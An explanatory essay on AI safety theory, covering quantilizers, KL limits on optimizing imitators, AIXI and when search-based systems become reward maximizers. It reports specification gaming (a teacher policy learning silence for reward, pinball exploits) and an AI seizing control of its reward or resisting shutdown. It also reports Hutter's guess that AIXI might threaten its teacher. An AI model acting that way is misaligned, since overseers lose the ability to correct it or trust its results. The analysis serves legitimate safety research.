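All the evaluators so far can be wrong about the thing they evaluate, whereas a proof assistant such as Lean accepts only valid proofs.

Even a small verifier error rate matters when correct answers are rare. Suppose a learned verifier accepts every correct answer and 1% of wrong ones. If half of all attempts are correct, 99% of the accepted answers are correct. If only one attempt in a thousand is correct, that share falls to about 9%. More attempts make it more likely that the verifier accepts something, but they don't change the share. With a checker that never accepts a wrong answer, every accepted answer is correct, no matter how rare correct answers are or how long the search runs.

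More search helps in formal mathematics, where AlphaProof used it, as long as the search doesn't discard good partial proofs too early. Yu and colleagues point out that coverage is the right measure for this, because a reliable checker can pick the correct solution out of any number of attempts. They also mention writing code, but tests are usually a weaker check than a proof. A program can pass every test by storing the expected outputs and still fail on any other input.

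Even when a proof is checked exactly, the statement it proves may be mistranslated. In Lean, for example, subtracting 3 from 2 as natural numbers gives 0, so a formula copied from a textbook may change its meaning. If someone accidentally writes contradictory assumptions, any conclusion follows from them, and Lean will correctly accept the proof.

A stronger search is more likely to find such an accident, especially if it can choose among several translations of the same problem. Suppose a program makes 100 formal versions of a hard conjecture, and five are easy to prove because they were mistranslated. If the program can't prove the real conjecture, every proof it finds will be of a mistranslated version. Lean will accept these proofs, and someone will have to compare the formal statements with the original conjecture to notice the mistakes.

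## Does the predictor keep the search close to ordinary behaviour?

The searches in the previous section went wrong when they reached outputs that the evaluator misjudged. A sequence model might make such outputs hard to reach, because it proposes only what people, or a recorded policy, might do next. Janner and colleagues relied on this to argue that the Trajectory Transformer's planner needs no safeguard against model errors. The same argument could apply to harmful actions. If people almost never do something disastrous, a program that chooses among a few things people might do should almost never do it either.

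In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Cohen and Hutter give a simple version of this argument for a predictor without search. No human has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few people would accept human extinction if they did. Training pushes an imitator to act as a person would, and taking control and letting everyone die would be an extremely poor imitation.

Cohen and Hutter also answer an objection about simplicity. "Achieve X in the best possible way" is often a simpler rule than "achieve X as a person would", so a learner that prefers simple rules might adopt it. They reply that the learner has to fit all its data, and no human action in the data is optimal in the sense of first taking over the world to ensure success. Even very thorough human work is therefore easy to distinguish from optimal behaviour. Their argument covers sampling from the predictor,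 but not a search that selects among the samples.

### Taylor's quantilizer

The quantilizer is the best formal version of the hope that a predictor will keep the search close to ordinary behaviour. Jessica Taylor proposed it at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the theory of AI safety, and MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarizes it. The designer chooses a fraction *q* and a base distribution over actions, such as the probability that a person would take each one. The quantilizer ranks the actions by expected utility, keeps the top fraction *q* of the distribution, and draws one of the remaining actions at random. With *q* = 1 it imitates the base distribution, and as *q* approaches zero it becomes a maximizer over the actions the base might take.

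The utility function may leave out things that matter. For example, a system meant to lower cancer rates could do so by spreading some other fatal illness. A maximizer would choose this plan if it scored highest, but a quantilizer would rarely choose it because hardly any person would.

Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, states the property behind the guarantee. Let *D*(*a*) be the probability of action *a* under the base and *Q*(*a*) its probability under the quantilizer. The actions in the top fraction have a total base probability of *q*, so dividing by *q* makes their probabilities add up to 1:

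*Q*(*a*) = *D*(*a*)/*q* for actions in the top fraction, and 0 for the rest

An action that straddles the cutoff gets whatever probability is left over, which is never more than *D*(*a*)/*q*. Now let *c*(*a*) be the harm an action does, which is zero or positive. Multiplying by *c*(*a*) and adding over all actions gives

Σ *Q*(*a*) *c*(*a*) ≤ (1/*q*) × Σ *D*(*a*) *c*(*a*)

A quantilizer's expected harm is therefore at most 1/*q* times that of the base distribution. If it draws from the top 1% of actions, the limit is 100 times. This bound holds even for harms the designer didn't anticipate.

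Taylor also proved that this is the best possible guarantee for a designer who knows only the average harm under the base. If another rule makes one action *r* times as likely, and all the harm lies in that action, the rule multiplies the expected harm by *r*. The designer cannot rule this out for any action, so they have to cap the factor for every action. Under a cap of 1/*q*, they get the most utility by raising the best actions to the cap and dropping the others, which is what a quantilizer does. A commenter on *explained simply quantilizers*, an online discussion, considers this theorem the important part of the work, since the idea of staying near a safe policy is already common in training.

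The same commenter suggests best-of-*n* as a simpler method that is almost as good. It has the same cap as a quantilizer with *q* = 1/*n*, but its outputs rank lower with the evaluator. The best of 10 samples is at the 91st percentile on average, while a draw from the top tenth is at the 95th.

### When the guarantee fails

The protection this bound gives depends on how safe the base distribution is. If ordinary actions cause a disaster one time in a hundred, drawing from the top 1% of them may cause one every time.

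The bound also assumes that the utility function omits only harms, not benefits. Suppose 1% of people's actions have a hidden effect worth −100 and another 1% have one worth +100, so the two cancel out. If the harmful actions rank highest, a quantilizer with *q* = 0.01 picks only those and averages −100. Carey proves that a weaker guarantee holds when the hidden benefits have an upper limit. When hidden effects have no limit in either direction, only plain imitation has a guarantee.

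Repeated decisions are another weakness that MIRI acknowledges. The caps on separate decisions multiply, as they do in stepwise search.

A quantilizer might also delegate its task to a maximizer. MIRI argues that it will avoid this as long as the base distribution gives such delegation a very low probability. That is harder to assume for a language model, which may routinely write optimizers. AlphaEvolve's models, for example, wrote search programs because that was a good way to solve the problem.

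Carey tested quantilizers in three simulated environments where the given reward differed from the true one. In one, a pinball game, a player can score indefinitely by trapping the ball between two bumpers, which Carey counted as cheating. The quantilizers were networks that imitated only the human demonstrations with the highest given reward. Carey compared them with a maximizer, which was an ordinary reinforcement learning agent.

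The maximizers exploited the given reward in all three environments, and the quantilizers got better true results. But plain imitation of all the demonstrations did somewhat better than the quantilizers in two of the three. A quantilizer clearly beat imitation only in Hopper, where the given reward was for leaning forward, and only with *q* = 0.01. The experiments are therefore stronger evidence that maximizing is bad than that quantilizing is worth the trouble. Carey's networks also only approximated true quantilizers. An advocate of a related idea, risk-averse AI, said in a comment on the newsletter of the research group Forethought that how to train a quantilizer is an open problem.

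### Applying the bound to real searches

Suppose a base model causes a certain harm once in a million answers. The table gives the maximum probability of that harm under each method, whatever the evaluator prefers.

| Method | Largest factor for any answer | Probability of the harm, at most |
|---|---|---|
| One sample | 1 | 0.0001% |
| Best of 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.1% |
| Best of 60,000 (KL divergence of 10) | 60,000 | 6% |
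| Best of five at each of ten steps | 9.8 million | no limit |
| Any policy with a KL divergence of 10 | not fixed | 76% |

For the stepwise search, the factor is larger than a million, so the bound no longer limits the probability of the harm. The harm can still be unlikely. If a single bad step causes it, and each step has a one-in-a-million chance of being that step, the search raises the total probability over ten steps to at most 50 in a million. This guarantee disappears when the harm takes many steps and the evaluator favors each one.

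The last row applies to reinforcement learning with a limit on KL divergence. The limit restricts only the average shift, so a policy can use all of it to make one rare behavior more likely. With a limit of 13.8 nats, the natural logarithm of a million, the policy could produce the harm every time. Best-of-*n* with the same divergence is much safer in the worst case.

But that safety requires a lot of computation. Drawing a thousand samples takes a thousand times the computation of drawing one, and provides a factor of 1,000, or about ten bits, of selection. *Quantilizers and Generative Models*, an online essay, argues that this is too little selection for that much computation, and that developers would probably do better to train a larger model for longer.

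### A model of people can differ from people

Using the bound requires knowing how often the base model causes the harm. Showing by sampling alone that the rate is below one in a million, with 95% confidence, would require about three million answers, none of which cause the harm.

*Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) uses a tree search instead. The search repeatedly extends the partial text that looks most likely to become harmful. Once a text is harmful, the search stops extending it and adds its probability to a running total. This total is a rigorous lower bound on how often the model produces harmful text, and it can only rise as the search continues. A high lower bound would show that a model is unsafe to search over, but Taylor's guarantee requires an upper bound.

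Even a perfect measurement would describe the model, not the people it imitates. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* points out that a quantilizer loses its guarantee relative to normal human actions when its base distribution is a generative model. This is a real concern because training heavily penalizes a model for giving low probability to something people do, but hardly at all for giving a little probability to something they never do.

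Suppose people never take action X in some situation, but the model gives it a probability of 1%. The model then gives each action people do take 99% of the correct probability, which raises its loss by only 0.01 nats per prediction. If X scores highest, choosing the highest-scoring of 100 samples selects X 63% of the time. A cap set as a multiple of the human probability would have kept X at zero.

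### Simple behavior in new situations

Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) prove in *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* that even an ideal imitator has this weakness. Cohen and his co-author Hutter defend pure imitation, but they warn against adding an optimizer to it.

The imitator considers every computer program that could predict people's actions. A program that is *L* bits long starts with a weight of 2⁻ᴸ, so simpler programs count for more. Each program gains or loses weight according to how well it predicts the data, and the imitator's prediction is the weighted average of the programs' predictions. This method is called Solomonoff induction, and no real computer can carry it out exactly. An agent then maximizes utility, subject to a limit on its KL divergence from the imitator over its lifetime. The proof has four steps.

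1. Take any program that predicts people, and write a variant that makes identical predictions until some event happens for the first time. After the event, the variant predicts actions that achieve nearly the highest possible utility.
2. The variant needs only a little extra code, to describe the event, the utility function and a target level of utility, and to search for a policy that reaches the target. If this takes Δ more bits, the variant starts with at least 2^(−Δ) times the weight of the original.
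3. Until the event happens, the two programs make the same predictions, so no data can change the ratio of their weights.
4. When the event happens, the variants together therefore have at least 2^(−Δ) of the total weight. An agent that starts to follow the near-optimal policy at that point has a KL divergence from the imitator of at most Δ bits for the rest of its life.

If Δ were 40 bits (a made-up figure), the total would be about 28 nats. Averaged over a million tokens, that is about 0.00003 nats per token, which would look like almost no change.

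Near-optimal policies can have short descriptions because "get as much reward as possible" is a short instruction, however complicated the resulting behavior. Cohen and colleagues are most concerned about an agent that can secure the highest reward permanently only by taking control of how people assign it. The theorem shows that the KL limit would permit this even if no human in the data would ever do it, but not that a particular agent is clever enough to find such a policy.

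Longer training helps very little. The size of Δ doesn't depend on the amount of data, except that simple events become less likely to be new. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest new event still to come grows more slowly than every computable function that tends to infinity. Their proof uses the arrival of a particular time step as the event, because this is always new and sometimes easy to describe (the billionth step, for example). The agent can also imitate people until such an event occurs, which saves its KL allowance.

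### How much search this would take

The theorem is compatible with the argument that pure imitation is safe. With Δ at 40 bits, step 4 guarantees a probability of only about one in a trillion. If the imitator's probability is actually that small, someone who samples from it will practically never see the dangerous policy.

Best-of-1,000 would hardly change this, since it could return the policy at most about once in a billion tries. So the predictor does limit the short searches that people run over complete answers. But a stepwise search that keeps the best of five options each time could, in principle, overcome a factor of a trillion in only 18 steps, although the evaluator would have to prefer the dangerous option at every step. Reinforcement learning has no such cap, because it can gradually make a rare behavior common, and the theorem is mainly about reinforcement learning agents.

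### The silent teacher

To test whether something similar happens in practice, Cohen and colleagues fine-tuned Mixtral-8x7B, an open language model. The fine-tuned policy wrote a teacher's lines in a conversation, and the original model wrote the student's. After each of the student's replies, the policy received a reward between 0 and 1, based on how positive a small sentiment classifier rated the reply. Each conversation ended at 256 tokens.

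Cohen and colleagues limited the policy's KL divergence from the original Mixtral model to 10 or 20 nats over the whole conversation. They built this limit into the policy's design because an ordinary per-token penalty either stopped all learning or had no effect once the policy had found a high-reward strategy.

The teacher policy learned to say nothing, because an empty reply from the student counts as neutral and earns 0.5, and short turns leave room for more of them. With a budget of 20 nats, the teacher used much of it early on to establish a pattern of mutual silence, which the model then continued using little more of the budget. It also switched from double to single line spacing to fit in more turns. With 10 nats, it couldn't fully enforce the silence, but used almost all its budget trying. GPT-3.5 compared pairs of transcripts and usually preferred the less optimized teacher.

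| Comparison | More optimized teacher judged better | More optimized teacher judged more complex |
|---|---|---|
| 10 nats against the original model | 15.3% | 29.0% |
| 20 nats against the original model | 11.3% | 4.0% |
| 20 nats against 10 nats | 17.7% | 14.3% |

A budget of 10 nats lets the policy always do something that the model does only once in about 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who repeatedly says nothing to a student who apologizes for being a bother. If they are right, the policy stayed within 10 nats of the model but moved more than 10 nats from the behaviour of the people whose text the model was trained on.

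They also doubled the length of the conversations without raising the budget, which halved the average divergence per token. Silence was about as common as before with a budget of 10 nats and more common with 20. A low average divergence per token is therefore poor evidence that a policy behaves normally.

The experiment supports only part of the theory. It shows an optimizer steering a predictor into simple behavior that people rarely show, but that behavior was silence, which is simple for reasons unrelated to maximizing reward. Cohen and colleagues say the model and the training were both too weak to test the theorem. The experiment also used fine-tuning instead of a search at the time of use.

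### Overconfident imitators

The theorem depends on an imitator that stays uncertain in unfamiliar situations, and real networks may not. In *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations*, Rudner, Lu and colleagues (2022) trained networks to imitate experts at simulated robot tasks, such as opening a door with a robotic hand. Each network predicted an action and its uncertainty about that action. The uncertainty fell almost to zero far from the demonstrations, where the network had the least basis for a prediction.

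Such an imitator constrains an agent tightly in new situations, because even a small departure from its prediction produces a very large KL divergence. Its predictions in those situations are often poor, so the agent stays close to a bad guess. Rudner and colleagues found that this made learning slow and unstable. They switched to a statistical model whose uncertainty grows with distance from the data, and their agents learned much better. By the theorem's reasoning, the same fix should also give an agent more freedom in the situations where nobody has shown it what to do. The Mixtral experiment gives some reason to think that language models already leave an optimizer room to exploit.

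### An imitator that asks for help

Cohen and colleagues propose a different base for the optimizer, an imitator from earlier work by Cohen, Hutter and Neel Nanda. It keeps a set of plausible models of the people it imitates, and gives each action the lowest probability that any model assigns it. These probabilities usually add up to less than 1, and with the remaining probability the imitator asks a person what to do.

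Suppose three plausible models give action X probabilities of 0.2, 0.1 and 0, and action Y the rest. The imitator uses the lowest probability for each action, so X gets 0, Y gets 0.8, and it asks for help the remaining 20% of the time. An equally weighted average would have given X a probability of 0.1, which an optimizer could amplify.

If the set of models includes a correct model of the people, the cautious imitator never gives an action more probability than they do. Any KL limit relative to the imitator is therefore at least as strict as the same limit relative to the people. If the people never do something, a policy within any finite KL limit never does it either. The earlier work also proved that the imitator's requests for help become rarer over time.

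The agent needs a person on hand to answer, and keeping it close to human behavior may limit how far it can surpass people. The greater obstacle is that nobody knows how to approximate this imitator well with a realistic amount of computation. Cohen and colleagues suggest that an ensemble of separately trained models might be a start, but they are reluctant to endorse one where a catastrophe is possible, unless there is a strong argument that the ensemble covers every plausible explanation of the data.

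## Is a predictor with a search procedure an expected-reward maximizer?

The ideal imitator in the previous section predicts people using Solomonoff induction. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (Hutter, 2003) applies the same method to an agent's whole environment and combines it with sequential decision theory, which gives the best action when the probabilities are known. The resulting agent, AIXI, is a sequence predictor with a search procedure, and it maximizes expected reward by definition.

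### AIXI in one line

AIXI works in cycles. In cycle *k* it takes an action *a_k*, and the environment returns an observation *o_k* and a reward *r_k*. The last cycle of its life is *m*. Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, writes the rule for choosing *a_k* in a single line, given here in slightly different notation. AIXI takes the action that attains the first maximum in

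```
max    sum       ...   max    sum        [ r_k + ... + r_m ]  ×   sum  2^(−length of q)
a_k    o_k,r_k         a_m    o_m,r_m                              q
```

The formula is easiest to read from right to left.

1. The last sum runs over every program *q* that would turn AIXI's actions into exactly this history of observations and rewards. Each such program is a possible explanation of the world. As before, a program's weight halves with every extra bit of length. AIXI learns by dropping programs that got a past observation wrong.
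2. The bracket is the total reward from now until the end of AIXI's life.
3. Each sum over *o* and *r* averages over what the environment might do next, using the weights of the programs.
4. Each maximum picks the best action at that point.

Maximizing and averaging alternate because AIXI can base a later action on what it has seen by then, but not on what it will see afterward. In the gamble from the first section, AIXI would therefore take the safe action once it had learned the odds.

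AIXI maximizes expected reward according to its own predictions, which can be bad. Those predictions give more weight to shorter programs, but which programs are short depends on the programming language, and Hutter's definition leaves that choice open. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) shows that AIXI doesn't explore enough to lose its initial bias. It can score arbitrarily close to the minimum on a measure based on a different language. Calling a system an expected-reward maximizer therefore describes how it chooses actions and implies little about how much reward it will get.

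No computer can run AIXI exactly. A program could only approximate AIXI's choices more and more closely, without knowing when it had reached the right one. Hutter imagines a robot with an AIXI brain and guesses that it would probably improve itself, and copy itself if it expected the copies to be useful. He also lists manipulating or threatening its teacher to get more reward. He thinks it probably wouldn't tamper with its reward system, because it would then die and lose its long-term reward. He expects much of its behavior to depend on its upbringing.

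### A version that runs

*A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation* (Veness, Ng and colleagues, 2009) presents a working agent built on this plan, twelve years before the Trajectory Transformer. The agent, MC-AIXI-CTW, replaces each half of AIXI with an approximation that a desktop computer can run.

The predictor is context tree weighting, a data compression method. It encodes observations and rewards as bits and predicts each bit from the previous 32 to 96 bits. Each tree is a set of rules such as "if the last two bits were 1 and then 0, the next bit is 1 with probability 0.3". The method estimates these probabilities by counting. After *a* zeros and *b* ones in the same context, the probability of another 1 is (*b* + ½)/(*a* + *b* + 1), so one zero and three ones give 0.7. The predictor averages over all trees up to the maximum depth, giving simpler trees more weight. There are too many trees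 to list, but a shortcut computes the average in time per bit proportional to the depth.

The program adds each action to the history but does not update the counts for it. The predictor therefore uses actions to predict what follows but never learns to predict the actions themselves.

Veness and colleagues searched with a form of MCTS that has two kinds of node. At a decision node, the program picks an action using a formula much like RAP's. At a chance node, it draws an observation and a reward from the predictor. A node's value is the average return of the simulated futures that passed through it. With enough simulations, these averages converge to the values that the full alternation of maxima and sums would give.

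One of their tests shows why the alternation matters. A tiger is behind one of two doors and a pot of gold is behind the other. Opening the door with the gold gives a reward of 10, and opening the door with the tiger gives −100. Listening gives −1 and identifies the tiger's door correctly 85% of the time. Opening a door at once has an expected reward of −45. This rises to −6.5 after one report and to about 6.7 after two reports that agree, because two reports that agree are wrong only 3% of the time. An expected-reward maximizer therefore listens first. A search for the single best future has the same optimism bias as the trajectory planners. It would open a door immediately, because it can find a future where the gold is behind that door, and listening first would only lower the reward by 1.

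MC-AIXI-CTW learned the game by trial and error, without knowing the rules, and averaged a reward of 1.12 per step. The best strategy is to listen until one door has two more reports than the other, which earns about 1.08 per step in the long run, so the agent's score was as good as possible, allowing for luck. Choosing each action took 25,000 simulations and about ten seconds.

The agent matched or beat two rival programs on eight small tasks, including tic-tac-toe and a simplified poker. Looking several steps ahead made a large difference in only one, a version of the tiger game in which the agent must sit to hear the tiger and stand to open a door. In that game, the tree search averaged a reward of 3.97 per step, compared with −0.97 for a search that compared only first actions. In a version of Pac-Man with a restricted view, the agent learned to avoid walls, find food and flee from ghosts,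 but not to chase the ghosts after eating a power pill. Veness and colleagues thought it unrealistic to expect the agent to handle real images or sound because its predictor was too simple.

### What a system would need

MC-AIXI-CTW approximately maximizes expected reward, and nobody has reason to fear it. It chose among two to nine actions and looked 2 to 12 steps ahead. So it helps to separate what makes a system a maximizer from what would make a maximizer dangerous. To count as an expected-reward maximizer, a system needs three things:

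- **An objective about the world.** It scores the predicted consequences of its actions, and not merely the quality of a text.
- **Averaging over chance.** It compares actions by their average results, not by the best result it can imagine.
- **Actions as interventions.** Its predictions treat its own actions as choices it makes, and not as clues about facts it can't see.

Instrumental convergence, the tendency to gather resources and resist shutdown, depends on three more:

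- **A long horizon.** Resources and survival pay off late, so a planner that looks five steps ahead has little use for them.
- **A wide range of options.** The search has to be able to reach actions such as acquiring money or disabling a monitor.
- **A persistent objective.** If the objective lapses when a task ends, the system gains nothing by lasting longer than the task.

AIXI meets all six requirements by definition. MC-AIXI-CTW approximately meets those for a maximizer and keeps one objective throughout a game, but it plans over a very short horizon and chooses among very few options.

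### Actions as evidence

The requirement about interventions is the least obvious, because a system can fail it even if its model predicts the training data perfectly. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch et al., 2021) illustrates this with two boxes, one containing a prize worth +1 and the other a frog worth −1. The training data come from an expert who knows where the prize is and always opens that box. A model trained only on the expert's choices and results correctly learns that whoever opens a box finds the prize.

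Now suppose a program uses this model to act. It has no information about where the prize is, so it picks box 1 at random. The model treats that choice as evidence that the prize is there, since the expert would have opened box 1 only if it was. The model therefore predicts the prize with certainty, when the real probability is one half. Ortega and colleagues call this a self-delusion.

With θ for the hidden fact, *a* for the action and *o* for the result, the two ways of updating are

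action as evidence: P(θ | *a*, *o*) ∝ P(θ) × P(*a* | θ) × P(*o* | θ, *a*)

action as intervention: P(θ | do(*a*), *o*) ∝ P(θ) × P(*o* | θ, *a*)

The symbol ∝ means "proportional to", and do(*a*) marks an action that the system chose without knowing θ. The second formula leaves out P(*a* | θ), the probability that the expert would have taken this action if θ were true. The system can then learn about θ from the effects of its action, but not from the fact that it chose that action.

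The problem remains even if a planner averages this model's predictions over chance outcomes. Suppose a third option pays 0.5 for certain. The planner values each box at 1 and the third option at 0.5, so it opens a box and earns 0 on average.

The delusion can also reinforce itself. Ortega and colleagues simulated five slot machines. The best pays 75% of the time and the others 25%. A noisy expert who knows which machine is best plays it 60% of the time and each of the others 10%. A model of this expert then plays twenty rounds without being told which machine is best. If the model treats its own choices as evidence, playing machine 3 once multiplies the odds that machine 3 is the best, compared with any other machine, by 0.6/0.1 = 6. If the machine then pays nothing, those odds fall only by a factor of 3, so they are still twice what they were before the play. In two of three sample runs,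 the model kept playing a wrong machine. When it treated its choices as interventions, it moved to the best machine in all three.

Return conditioning has a related flaw. The user's choice of a target return is also an action, but the model wrongly treats it as evidence about hidden facts. Language models similarly treat the text they generate as if an informed person had written it, once it is back in the context. A model that evaluates its own partial solutions, as in Tree of Thoughts, might therefore rate a step higher because it is already in the context, although Ortega and colleagues did not test this.

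Treating actions as evidence does little harm if the observations reveal what the experts knew. This is probably the case for the simulated robots in the Trajectory Transformer's tests, where the model sees the robot's full state. When the observations don't reveal it, one remedy is to let the system act during training and have an expert show what they would have done in the same situation. Ortega and colleagues considered learning this from recordings alone an open problem. MC-AIXI-CTW avoids the original problem because it learns from the results of its own actions, which never depended on knowledge it lacked.

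### Five searches compared

| Condition | Trajectory Transformer | Best-of-*n* | Tree of Thoughts | RAP | LATS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objective about the world | yes, predicted reward | no, score of a text | no, promise of a text | partly, a described world | yes, success at the task |
| Averages over chance | hardly | no outcomes predicted | no outcomes predicted | no, one outcome per action | partly |
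| Actions as interventions | no, but little is hidden | no outcomes predicted | no | no, but little is hidden | partly, it sees real results |
| Long horizon | 15 steps plus an estimate | one answer | 3 steps, or 5 to 10 in crosswords | about 7 steps | to the end of the task |
| Wide range of options | close to recorded actions | *n* samples | a few proposals per step | legal moves or a few samples | a few sampled commands |
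| Persistent objective | within one task | no | no | no | until success or the budget ends |

Like MC-AIXI-CTW, the Trajectory Transformer combines a learned sequence model with a search for reward, but it mostly ranks single predicted futures. Janner and colleagues came closer to an expected-reward maximizer in the maze experiments, because the Q-function they used there estimates the average return under better behavior than that in the recordings.

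RAP has no chance nodes, and the way it picks a final path from the search tree adds to the problem when outcomes depend on luck. Hao and colleagues found that returning the path with the highest reward in any single round often worked best. That is sensible for stacking blocks, but in a game of chance it would favor the luckiest round.

Each time its search passes through a node, LATS (Zhou et al.) averages the new return into the node's value. But it carries out each action only once and stores the result in the new node, so later passes reuse even a lucky result as if the action always produced it. LATS also stops when it succeeds, whereas a maximizer would keep looking for something better.

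Best-of-*n* looks the least like AIXI. Yao and colleagues treat it as a bandit, a problem with a single decision. But a small change to the evaluator would alter several entries in its column. Suppose a company samples a thousand sales letters and sends the one with the highest predicted sales, averaged over customers. The objective is now a real-world outcome, and the program averages over chance. It could still mispredict the effects of interventions. If salespeople had written long personal letters only to customers who were already about to buy, the evaluator would overrate such letters.

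None of the five systems meets all six conditions, so none is an expected-reward maximizer of the kind the classical arguments describe. However, most of the entries depend on settings an engineer can change.

### The model and the system around it

Janner and colleagues turned an imitator into a reward-seeking planner without retraining the network. For similar reasons, some AI safety writers hold that alignment is a property of the whole system, and that it is a mistake to call a model aligned. A developer can call a language model once for a single token, call it repeatedly to write an answer, or put it in a loop with internet access and a standing goal. Developers can also make the system more capable without changing the model, by giving it more tools or writing better code around it. Training a model to give polite and harmless replies therefore does not determine what a program built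 from thousands of those replies will do.

Proponents of this argument concede that some training might make safe systems easy to build from a model and dangerous ones hard. For example, a model that refuses to write the next step of a fraud is hard to use in a program that commits fraud, at least until someone splits the fraud into innocent-looking steps. The distinction between a model and the system built from it also works best when the search happens outside the model. In R1-Zero, the model itself already does part of what the surrounding program used to do.

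### Direct and amortized optimization

Conjecture's *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization*, an essay from an AI safety company, offers terms that apply on both sides of that boundary. Direct optimization computes an answer afresh for each situation *x*:

*a*\* = the action *a* with the highest score in situation *x*

Amortized optimization first collects many situations with good solutions, and then fits a function *f* to them:

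*f*\* = the function with the smallest total error over all pairs (*x*, solution)

After training, each new answer takes only one evaluation of *f*\*. The word "amortizing" comes from accounting, where a business spreads a large cost over many uses. If solving a problem directly takes 1,000 units of computation, while training takes a million and each answer then takes 1, amortizing uses less computation in total after about 1,000 problems.

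MCTS and AIXI are direct optimizers. Supervised learning is amortized, and so are the policies that ordinary reinforcement learning produces, because they repeat and extend behavior that earned reward during training. With unlimited computation, a direct optimizer finds the best possible solution, whereas an amortized one only reproduces the distribution of solutions in its data more exactly. For example, a chess program that searches needs only the rules and enough computing time, while an amortized player would need millions of games to learn from.

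Conjecture concludes that a planner's safety depends almost entirely on its reward function, because with enough computation it can behave in ways unlike anything it did before. An amortized system's behavior should stay near its training data, so developers can also control it through that data. If the data make dangerous behavior improbable, better training should make the system safer, and the main risk is that it generalizes wrongly. The essay predicts, with high uncertainty, that advanced AI will be a mostly amortized hybrid, because direct planning takes a great deal of computation where there are many options, much randomness and hidden information.

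All five systems in the table are such hybrids, since a trained model proposes the candidates and a search selects among them. The trained model's share of the work is a poor guide to safety, because the model may write every word of a ten-step argument while the search determines which argument the system outputs.

The essay itself raises a more serious problem, the inner search discussed earlier. If training produces a direct optimizer inside the network, people will overestimate how safe the system is.

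### How far planning can move behavior

Critics in online debates deny that a planner can depart arbitrarily far from its earlier behavior. They point out that computation costs money, so developers will run only as many simulations as they need for good performance. Defenders of the claim accept this but reply that a planner worth having keeps going for as long as further planning improves its results, and that more powerful systems can do more planning. They cite AlphaZero, which started from a network that played random moves and reached superhuman play by training repeatedly on the results of its own searches.

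The mathematics supports the defenders if the search may try every action. MC-AIXI-CTW completes each simulated future with a default policy that picks actions at random. Veness and colleagues note that with unlimited simulations the final values do not depend on this policy, so it affects only how long the search takes.

Search can take a very long time to try an action the network considers unlikely, however. In a selection formula like AlphaProof's, an untried action with probability π under the network gets a bonus of π√*N* after *N* simulations at that node (taking the exploration weight as 1). If the program estimates the action's value at 0.3 below that of the current favorite, it first tries the action when π√*N* exceeds 0.3. That takes about 90,000 simulations for an action with probability one in a thousand, and about 90 billion for one in a million. A trained policy thus delays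 unusual actions without ruling them out. If the program considers only a few actions sampled from the model, the limits on stepwise search apply instead, and running more simulations of the same tree doesn't remove them.

Another reply is that one round of search is like a single step of Newton's method, which solves an equation by repeatedly correcting a guess. If the comparison holds, there might be a limit to how far one search can move a policy. That limit would not constrain a developer who trains the model on the search's results and then searches again, as AlphaZero's developers did. Also, under Cohen and colleagues' theorem about ideal imitators, a near-optimal policy may be only a modest KL divergence from the original policy.

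### Strong optimization without an agent

The positions so far are all about whether a system is an agent, or how close it comes to being one. Another argument is that strong optimization is itself dangerous, and that agents are only one way it can do harm. A nuclear weapon, for example, has no goals but is highly optimized for its purpose.

Suppose someone asks a very capable language model for the best plan to get as many paperclips as possible by tomorrow. The model has no goal involving paperclips and keeps no memory of the request after answering. But the best plan may be a program that repeatedly calls the model, raises money, rents computers and guards against interruption, because such a program would get more paperclips than a person following instructions. If the user runs the program, it becomes an agent, even though no agent designed it. The language model would fail most of the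 conditions in the table, and the harm would result from how good its answer was. Marklund and colleagues' theorem fits this view, since the catastrophe in their formal model comes from competence at an incomplete objective.

The weak point is the assumption that the answer would be so good. A model trained only to predict text produces the kind of plans people write, most of which are mediocre. Conjecture makes a similar point about asking a language model for a textbook from the year 2100. The training data contains no such book, so a more accurate predictor would only give a more accurate version of what people today imagine the book would contain. An exceptionally good plan requires further optimization, such as a search over many plans or reinforcement learning on results. Developers now routinely add both, so the assumption is more plausible than it was. But someone also has to choose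 the score that this optimization raises, and the paperclip plan is dangerous only if that score rewards plans like it.
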